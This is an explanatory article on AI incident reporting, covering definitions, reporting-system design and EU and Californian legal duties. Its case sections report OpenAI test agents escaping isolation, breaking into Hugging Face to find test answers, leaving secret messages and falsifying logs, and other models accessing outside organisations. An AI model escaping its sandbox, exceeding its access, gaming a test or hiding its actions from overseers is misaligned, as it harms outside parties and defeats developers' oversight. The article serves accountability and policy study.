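# Incident reporting and accountability for failures of machine learning systems

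## What counts as an AI incident and what reporting it is for

Incident reporting is the practice of recording events in which a technology harmed people, or came close to it, and passing the record to someone who can act on it. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear operators and drug manufacturers have done this for decades, but the practice is new for artificial intelligence (AI). Most AI systems now in use rely on machine learning, in which developers fit a system's rules to data instead of writing them out, so nobody can tell from the code how the system will handle a new case. Tests before release catch some failures, but others appear only in use, when the system encounters unfamiliar users, deliberate attacks or purposes its developers didn't anticipate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists several such failures involving general-purpose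 AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that people use for many different tasks. In one case, a system helped criminals carry out a $25.6 million fraud, and in another, a system accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

When an AI incident happens, somebody has to notice it, tell others, find the cause, fix it and take responsibility for the damage. Few laws yet require any of this for AI in general. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. Some sectors, such as automated driving, have their own rules.

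### From flaw to incident

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a machine learning model for triage, which means ranking arriving patients by urgency. After the supplier sends out a software update, the model starts treating a missing breathing rate as a normal one, so patients whose breathing nobody has measured yet get urgency scores that are too low.

That defect is a flaw, a fault in a system that someone can report and repair before any event has occurred. The supplier's testers or an outside researcher could find it. Once the hospital installs the update, there is also a hazard, a condition that could lead to an incident. Hazard is the broader term because part of a hazard may lie outside the software. Here, the night shift is short of nurses and has got used to following the ranking without checking it.

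On the first night, the model puts a woman with a blood infection near the bottom of the list. A nurse walking past thinks she looks ill and takes her straight to a doctor. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. On the fourth night, no nurse walks past, and a man with the same infection waits five hours and ends up in intensive care. This is an incident, an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm.

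*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they disagree on whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event only if harm resulted. The EU's legal definition mostly does the same, but California's includes one kind of event that only raises the risk of harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, includes "near harm" events. The nurse's catch on the first night is therefore not an incident under the OECD's definition, but it might be what the OECD calls an "AI hazard", an event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm.

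Wei and Heim use "incident" for both near misses and harmful events. They divide the stage before any event into hazards and situations. A hazard is in the system itself, and it becomes a "situation" when the system enters surroundings where it can do damage. For the triage model, this happens on the day the hospital installs the update. In the full version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025) give a practical reason for separating faults from events, which is that different people find them. A tester can discover a fault by probing the model, while patients and nurses are usually the first to see the effects of an event.

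Even when people agree on terms, incidents are hard to count. Suppose the supplier sent the same update to forty hospitals and eleven patients came to harm. That could be one incident, eleven, or one for each hospital affected. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems, and any claim that AI incidents are rising or falling depends on the counting method used.

### What happens to a report

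An incident has to be detected before it can be reported. The supplier of the triage model might notice that average urgency scores fell on the day of the update, if it collects scores from its customers. Companies that run large AI services monitor them in layers. Fast automatic filters screen inputs and outputs, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flagged, and periodic reviews go through the stored logs. These layers produce many alerts that staff must check, and they still miss many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Cloud services are among the more closely watched computer systems, so the share that depends on human reports is probably higher for harms that show up in a patient's condition rather than in a server log.

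The next step is notification, and a good report can easily go to the wrong place. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the shop or service provider, while only 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. The nurse in the example would likely call the hospital's IT desk. Whether the supplier, let alone a regulator, hears about the problem depends on someone at that desk recognising that it lies in the model.

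Wei and Heim suggest that organisations report severe events in phases, with a first notice soon after discovery and details and findings later. Even simple fields in a report can be ambiguous. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the European Commission's reporting template has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define it. One hospital might enter the day the harm stopped and another the day the supplier repaired the model, which could be weeks apart.

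Whoever receives the notice then checks whether it is genuine, how serious it is, and whether it resembles anything else on file. One late diagnosis looks like an ordinary slip on a busy night, but three from different hospitals that installed the same update point to the software. The number and variety of reporters therefore matter. One study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft in the US are reported to the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that came from other sources.

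An investigation needs technical logs that show what input the model received and what score it gave. It also needs organisational records that show who approved the update, which checks they ran and what they knew about the risks. If nobody preserved this evidence, investigators can conclude little more than that the model made a mistake. With it, the supplier can repair the handling of missing values, and the hospital can bring back a nurse's check on low-ranked patients to address the part of the hazard that a software patch would not fix. Somebody should later confirm that both changes work.

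The last step is to share the lesson with those who were not involved, such as other hospitals and other suppliers whose models fill in missing values the same way. Established industries routinely follow a report through all these steps. Wei and Heim judge that the AI field does not yet do this, partly because it still lacks agreed categories and methods of investigation.

### Learning and accountability

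People who ask for incident reports usually want either learning or accountability. Learning means that those who build and use a system change it, or change how they work, so that the harm does not recur. Accountability means holding someone responsible for harm through penalties or orders to put things right, and thereby discouraging carelessness in others.

Much of the case for AI incident reporting rests on what people can learn from it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a reporting system can reveal new sources of risk without regulators having to specify in advance which harms to look for. It also argues that reporting is cheap compared with other forms of regulation, since a company bears a reporting cost only when an adverse event occurs. This slightly understates the cost, because the company also has to pay for year-round monitoring to notice such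 events.

Learning and accountability conflict over information. Suppose an engineer at the hospital skipped the usual trial run before installing the update. That engineer is the best witness for learning what went wrong. But if the account goes to an agency that can fine the hospital, the engineer has every reason to say little, and the hospital's lawyers have every reason to advise this. A system built for learning therefore tends to invite voluntary reports, even of minor incidents, protect the reporter's identity, and send the reports to a body that cannot punish. A system built for accountability tends instead to compel named organisations to report serious harm to a regulator, which can then follow up. Anonymous reports suit it less well because an investigator cannot go back to the source with questions.

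In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. A scheme that collected only cases of major harm would have missed nearly all of these reports. Nobody knows whether AI failures follow a similar distribution, and Wei and Heim make their argument conditional on it.

Incident reporting can make people safer by holding companies accountable, as well as by helping others learn from failures. When US states required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to their attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the prospect of having to report deterred unsafe practices. Some of those laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies relied on the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states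 that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Companies will look for ways around a duty to report, and a vague definition of an incident makes them easier to find.

Wei and Heim accept that one system could in theory serve both purposes, but they think this is rare in practice. They suggest that a government that wants both may need to build separate systems.

### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

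Wei and Heim derived a framework of seven dimensions from research on reporting in other industries, and the first dimension is the policy goal. Anyone who designs a reporting system makes a choice on each dimension, knowingly or not.

The second dimension is who reports to whom. Wei and Heim found seven arrangements in practice. Members of the public, outside parties such as doctors, employees, or whole companies may report to a government agency. Users may report to the company whose product they use. A government may report to a higher authority, as states do to international bodies. And a private organisation may run its own database. The choice of agency matters because people tend to trust an agency that cannot punish them.

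The third dimension is the type of incident. If the triage model injures a patient, that is a safety incident. If it ranks one ethnic group lower than another for no medical reason, that is a rights incident. If an outsider tampers with it, that is a security incident. One event can be several of these at once, yet most existing reporting systems do not accept both safety and rights reports. The fourth dimension, which Wei and Heim call the level of risk materialisation, is how far an event must progress toward harm before a report is due. The levels run from hazard through situation and near miss to actual harm.

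The fifth is enforcement. Reporting may be voluntary or mandatory, and mandates generally apply only to severe harm. The sixth is anonymity. A report may be open, so that everyone who sees it knows who made it; confidential, so that only a few trusted people know; or fully anonymous. The seventh is what the recipient does afterwards, which may be to share the information with selected parties, publish it, audit the organisation concerned, or take regulatory action against it.

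Many proposals for AI reporting systems skip several of these choices. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles that discussed such systems, and only three covered all seven dimensions. Twenty-one of the articles did not address anonymity, 18 did not say whether reporting would be mandatory, and 14 did not say what would happen after a report came in.

Wei and Heim then used the framework to classify 28 existing reporting systems, most of them American, in seven of the nine sectors they studied. Reporting in workplace safety and healthcare was too decentralised to classify, so those two sectors appear only in their discussion. The table shows the number of systems they assigned to each purpose and one finding or feature from each sector.

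| Sector | Learning | Accountability | Finding or feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 4 | 2 | The international agency runs separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors |
| Aviation | 6 | 1 | NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the best-known voluntary system; over 2 million reports since 1975 |
| Pesticides | 0 | 4 | Farm workers, doctors and poison centres all contribute; reports pass from local to national level |
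| Pharmaceuticals and medical devices | 1 | 6 | Manufacturers' compulsory reports make up an estimated 90% of the regulator's central database |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 0 | 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates |
| Dams | 2 | 0 | Independent databases work because government and industry engineers support them |
| Rail | 1 | 0 | Only 23 of 800 companies joined a scheme modelled on aviation's |
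| Workplace safety | – | – | Individual employers do much of the reporting |
| Healthcare | – | – | Patients and families help to identify incidents alongside staff |

No system in the table serves both purposes because Wei and Heim gave each one a single goal, though they acknowledge that real systems may mix the two. They base their claim that dual-purpose systems are rare on earlier research, including World Health Organization guidelines from 2005. The details of their classification suggest that the purposes may overlap more than this. Two of the FAA's programmes for employees count as learning systems, although a report can still lead to regulatory action.

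The classification shows a strong link between a system's purpose and who reports to it. All six channels for the general public serve accountability, and all four for employees serve learning. Of the six systems in which companies report to an agency, three serve accountability and three serve learning. For AI, legislators most need to decide the purpose of company reporting, because developers hold much of the relevant information and precedent does not settle the question.

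The rail result is a reason not to copy aviation's scheme too freely. NASA ran both schemes and their designs were similar, but most of the rail industry did not take part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing. Developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share data about their models, and the labour unions that help to run some of aviation's programmes hardly exist in AI.

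### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions on their own. They were supposed to be isolated during the test, but they communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

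Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI had its own security alert on 19 July and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. It made this public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

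In August, an outside inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research revealed the scale of the incident. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, California's law did not require OpenAI to report any of this.

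An earlier warning came in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. They had the damage repaired, and the tests resumed.

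## Reporting duties in the European Union

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI did report it to the European Union. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are used where mistakes can do grave damage, such as in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Both duties fall mainly on the provider, the party that develops a system or model or places it on the market. A company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority is a deployer.

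As of December 2026, only the Article 55 duty is clearly in operation, because in July the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under the Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes in its commentary, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
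- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The harm must have happened, as it did to the man in the hospital triage example who ended up in intensive care. The model gave him a low score, the staff followed the ranking, and the wait harmed him. If the rule did not include the word "indirectly", the supplier could argue that the hospital's staff caused the harm and that the supplier had nothing to report.

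Other parts of the definition are harder to apply. Read literally, "irreversible" excludes a power cut that engineers repair after six hours, however many people it affected. The item on fundamental rights, by contrast, sets no threshold of severity, so a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects a single applicant because of her ethnicity might have caused a serious incident. DLA Piper notes that industry has widely criticised the vague terms because companies cannot easily build reporting procedures around them.

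The Act required the Commission, the EU's executive, to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date and published a draft with a reporting template on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft's criteria for harm to property include whether the damage is permanent, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Its criteria for harm to the environment come from existing EU directives, which presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026.

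### Reports on high-risk systems

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page requires the provider to report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. This authority checks whether products on sale are safe and lawful. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If the hospital could not reach the provider of its triage model, it would have to take on the provider's duty to report.

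The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. It does not need proof. There is also an outer limit, which depends on the harm:

- Two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of laws protecting individuals that affects people in several member states.
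- Ten days for a death. Here a mere suspicion that the system was the cause is enough to require a report.
- Fifteen days for everything else.

The start of these periods is less clear. According to Taylor Wessing, they start once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has found a likely link to its system. Article 73 counts the fifteen days from when the provider "becomes aware of the serious incident". If the supplier of the triage model needed three weeks to trace a late diagnosis to its software, its report would be on time under Taylor Wessing's reading but could be late under the article's wording. The supplier might argue, though, that nobody can be aware of a serious AI incident before suspecting the AI.

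The text also starts the reporting period when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This may mean only that a deployer that has to report gets its own period. It could also mean that the supplier's period starts when the hospital learns of the incident, so the supplier would have only one day left if the hospital waited two weeks to tell it.

If time is short, a provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. After the triage failure, an engineer would naturally change the code and see whether the scores improve, which could destroy the evidence. The Act requires only notice, not permission, so the rule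 should not delay an urgent repair by much.

The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall. It must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it takes any action. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

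Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect a few days before that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the change to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that were supposed to supervise and assess high-risk systems.

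Under the amendments, obligations for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027. Obligations for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, start on 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a system in the first group already on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if it is substantially modified afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified.

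It is uncertain whether this postponement covers Article 73. The requirements for high-risk systems are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The *Article 73* page on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 2 August 2026 as the start date after the amendments had passed. If that date is right, a provider whose hiring tool causes a serious incident today must report it. Orrick, however, describes the delay as applying to "high-risk AI obligations" in general, which would naturally include a duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems.

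The second view makes better sense of the Act as a whole. The deployer's duty to tell the provider about incidents is in Chapter III, so if that chapter did not apply, a provider would have to report events that nobody was required to tell it about. It would also be odd to exempt existing systems from the safety requirements but not from the duty to report their failures. National authorities are therefore unlikely to receive routine reports under Article 73 before December 2027. Until a court or the Commission settles the matter, though, a provider that learns of a death would take a risk by not reporting it.

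Companies can't always tell whether their systems are high-risk. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026. Under that draft, a general-purpose chatbot or agent could count as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses consistently in its documentation, marketing and contracts, not just in its terms of service.

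The amendments also changed who will receive some reports. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, now has exclusive authority over most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. It has the same authority over AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Orrick explains that providers of these systems will send their incident reports to the AI Office. For example, OpenAI would report to the AI Office if it sold a hiring tool built on its own model, but an unrelated software company that built the same tool on OpenAI's model would report to a national authority. The exceptions are mainly in sectors that a specialised regulator already supervises.

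A fault in one model could cause incidents in dozens of products, and the reports would be split between the AI Office and authorities in up to 27 countries. National authorities must notify the Commission, which could then connect the reports, but only if they identify the underlying model.

### Reports on general-purpose models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, providers of such models must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The certification company Nemko notes that this duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The 2026 amendments did not postpone it.

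Article 55 does not define undue delay in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025, sets time limits. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories, including OpenAI, can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this in some other way. The time limits, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also sets out, run from the moment the provider learns that its model was involved. The table compares them with those of Article 73.

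| Harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | – |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | – | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

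The five-day category has no counterpart in the Act's definition of a serious incident. It includes cyberattacks involving the model and theft of the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy.

The first report under the Code gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, and the model involved. It also describes the evidence of the model's involvement, what the provider has done or plans to do, and what the provider recommends the AI Office do. Later reports add a root-cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed, along with related patterns the provider has noticed while monitoring the model. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

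Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and act legal notes that the Commission says the same in its template for these reports. This removes one reason companies might hesitate to report, but a provider can still be fined for whatever the report reveals.

The Code also covers near misses, a category missing from the Act. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that signatories must take near misses into account when they identify risks, and that a near miss can oblige them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. They do not have to file an incident report about a near miss, so if a developer's agent almost escapes from a test, other developers may never hear of it.

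### Overlap with other reporting laws

Several older EU laws also require reports when technology fails, and some of them replace part of the AI Act's reporting duty. If a high-risk AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights. The triage model is probably a medical device, since its purpose is to guide treatment. Its supplier would then report the case of the man in intensive care under the medical device rules, which set the same deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days. It would report under Article 73 if the model had ranked patients of one ethnic group lower for no medical reason. A similar exception applies to other high-risk uses when the provider already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law.

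Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must normally notify its data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. This duty began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

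| Law | Who reports | Recipient | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authority or AI Office | Uncertain; high-risk requirements start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
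| Medical device rules | Manufacturers | National authority | Applies |
| GDPR | Organisations that control personal data | Data protection authority | Applies |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | National cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Applies since September 2026 |

One event can trigger several of these duties. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in hiring software that employers install on their own computers, copies the applicants' files and changes the rankings to disadvantage older applicants. The software's manufacturer has 24 hours to first warn of the flaw, and the employer has 72 hours to report the stolen files. Once Article 73 applies, the manufacturer would also have up to 15 days to report the discrimination. Three authorities would each receive a report on only part of the incident. The Commission asked for comments on this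 overlap when it published its draft guidance.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. OpenAI had traced the breach to its models on 20 July 2026, so its first report was due by 25 July if the Code's five-day limit applied. Hennis wrote in early September that neither the Commission nor OpenAI had disclosed when the report arrived.

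Lawyers disagree on whether OpenAI had to file the report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. The answer depends on the harm, the Act's exemption for testing and the models involved.

EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, so taking private data from Hugging Face may breach obligations that protect such rights. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, since one company's models broke into another's systems. But the Act's list of harms does not mention cybersecurity, and a sceptic can object that a voluntary code cannot expand a legal duty.

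The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents were being tested. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thinks that the legislators never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. If he is right, OpenAI had no duty to report, regardless of the damage its agents did.

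A Commission official read the Act differently, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce it in the testing phase, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU, and that the Commission compares such cases to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

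Scannell's reading is persuasive for events inside a test, which an exemption for testing is meant to protect, but less persuasive for an attack on an outside company that never agreed to take part. The Commission's reading addresses that problem, but it makes the duty to report depend on where the damage falls. The Commission's argument would have failed if the same agents had broken into an American company with no European customers, or if OpenAI had stopped them at the edge of the test environment. In either case, the warning for other developers would have been just as useful.

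Reporting duties could also depend on which models were involved. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. Obligations tied to the market are easier to apply to a released model than to one used only inside the company. An escape involving only unreleased models would therefore be a weaker case for reporting, even though such models are often a developer's most capable.

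Hennis argues that OpenAI had no duty to report a different event, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no account pointed to a breach of fundamental rights, and a wiki full of agents' messages is hardly serious harm to property. Hennis believed that OpenAI had reported this event anyway, but Euractiv reported ten days later that it had not, and that OpenAI's report concerned Hugging Face. The mistake does not affect the legal argument, but the argument applies only in part to the Hugging Face incident, because there the agents broke into a company's systems and took data.

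OpenAI did not file a report on a third event either. In September, independent security researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and had looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the matter and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. If so, OpenAI has room to do this under the Act, because the company that had the incident is the first to judge how serious it was.

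### Fines for failing to report

A provider that breaks the reporting rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or, if higher, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. Authorities can also issue warnings, restrict sales, withdraw a product or publicise their enforcement action, and affected users may bring civil claims.

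Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models, with the same two ceilings, if they breach the Act's obligations, fail to answer a formal request for information, or give a misleading answer. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the duty to report serious incidents already existed, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

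The Commission has since begun to use these powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The request to Anthropic followed an incident in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission's panel of independent scientific advisers had also expressed concern that many incidents may go unreported.

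*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

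## Reporting duties for frontier developers in the United States

California was the first US state to require incident reports from frontier developers. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter deadline but the same definition of a reportable incident. Federal agencies published a much wider definition in voluntary guidance in October 2026.

Under both state laws, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

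### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires frontier developers to report every "critical safety incident". New York later adopted California's definition, and the wording is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Four kinds of event qualify:

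- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

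A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime (such as murder or theft) without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

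California's threshold for reporting is much higher than the EU's. If a chatbot gave one user fatal medical advice, the EU's Code of Practice would give its provider ten days to report the death. California would probably not require a report, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model, and one death is far below the state's threshold for a catastrophe.

The law's reporting section, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts people in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule covers only critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have already happened, so the rule mostly helps when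 that harm could continue or spread.

The reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The state could therefore never learn what caused an incident, whereas the EU's Code requires a root-cause analysis and regular updates.

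Members of the public can use the same reporting channel. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. Keeping this information both anonymous and useful will be hard, because there are few frontier developers and probably few qualifying incidents. If the office received only one report in a year, it would have to either say almost nothing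 or make the company easy to identify.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In the EU, the maximum for a company of this size is at least €15 million.

### The Hugging Face incident under California's definition

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The incident clearly did not meet the threshold for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

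The first kind concerns model weights, and no account of the incident describes a theft of a frontier model's weights or an injury.

The second kind concerns catastrophic risk. The agents' behaviour fits this kind better than the damage does, because they carried out a cyberattack that no human had directed and evaded OpenAI's control. But the law defines catastrophic risk by its outcome, namely mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, so the more natural reading is that an incident qualifies only if it causes harm on that scale. One could instead argue that the risk materialises as soon as a model behaves this way, which would make any resulting harm reportable.

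The third kind is loss of control. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt.

The fourth kind, deception, is much harder to rule out because it doesn't require an injury. Mission Local reports that, according to the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, the agents left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs. This looks like deception that undermines a developer's monitoring. The exception for tests may not apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit this behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well models could hack, not whether they would deceive its staff.

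The remaining condition is that the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law gives no way to measure this. The agents attacked an outside company without instructions, which suggests that a later, more capable group could do far more harm. But these agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and Hugging Face stopped them. Either conclusion is arguable, and the developer, which makes the first judgement, has an interest in concluding that the risk did not increase.

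Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report "every cybersecurity incident". That is a fair description of the law and explains why the break-in was not reportable, but it leaves open whether the agents' deception of OpenAI had to be reported.

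According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the other incidents that became public over the summer, in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside organisations and OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

### Proposals to widen California's law

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the thresholds for an incident report when SB 53 passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Because the reports are confidential, the public can't tell a year without critical incidents from a year in which companies failed to report them.

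Before writing SB 53, state senator Scott Wiener wrote a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, and to maintain a way to shut them down. Eight of California's members of Congress called the bill's concerns "hypothetical", and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because the bill could be triggered in several ways. His claim is plausible but hard to test, since no official ever applied the bill.

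Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

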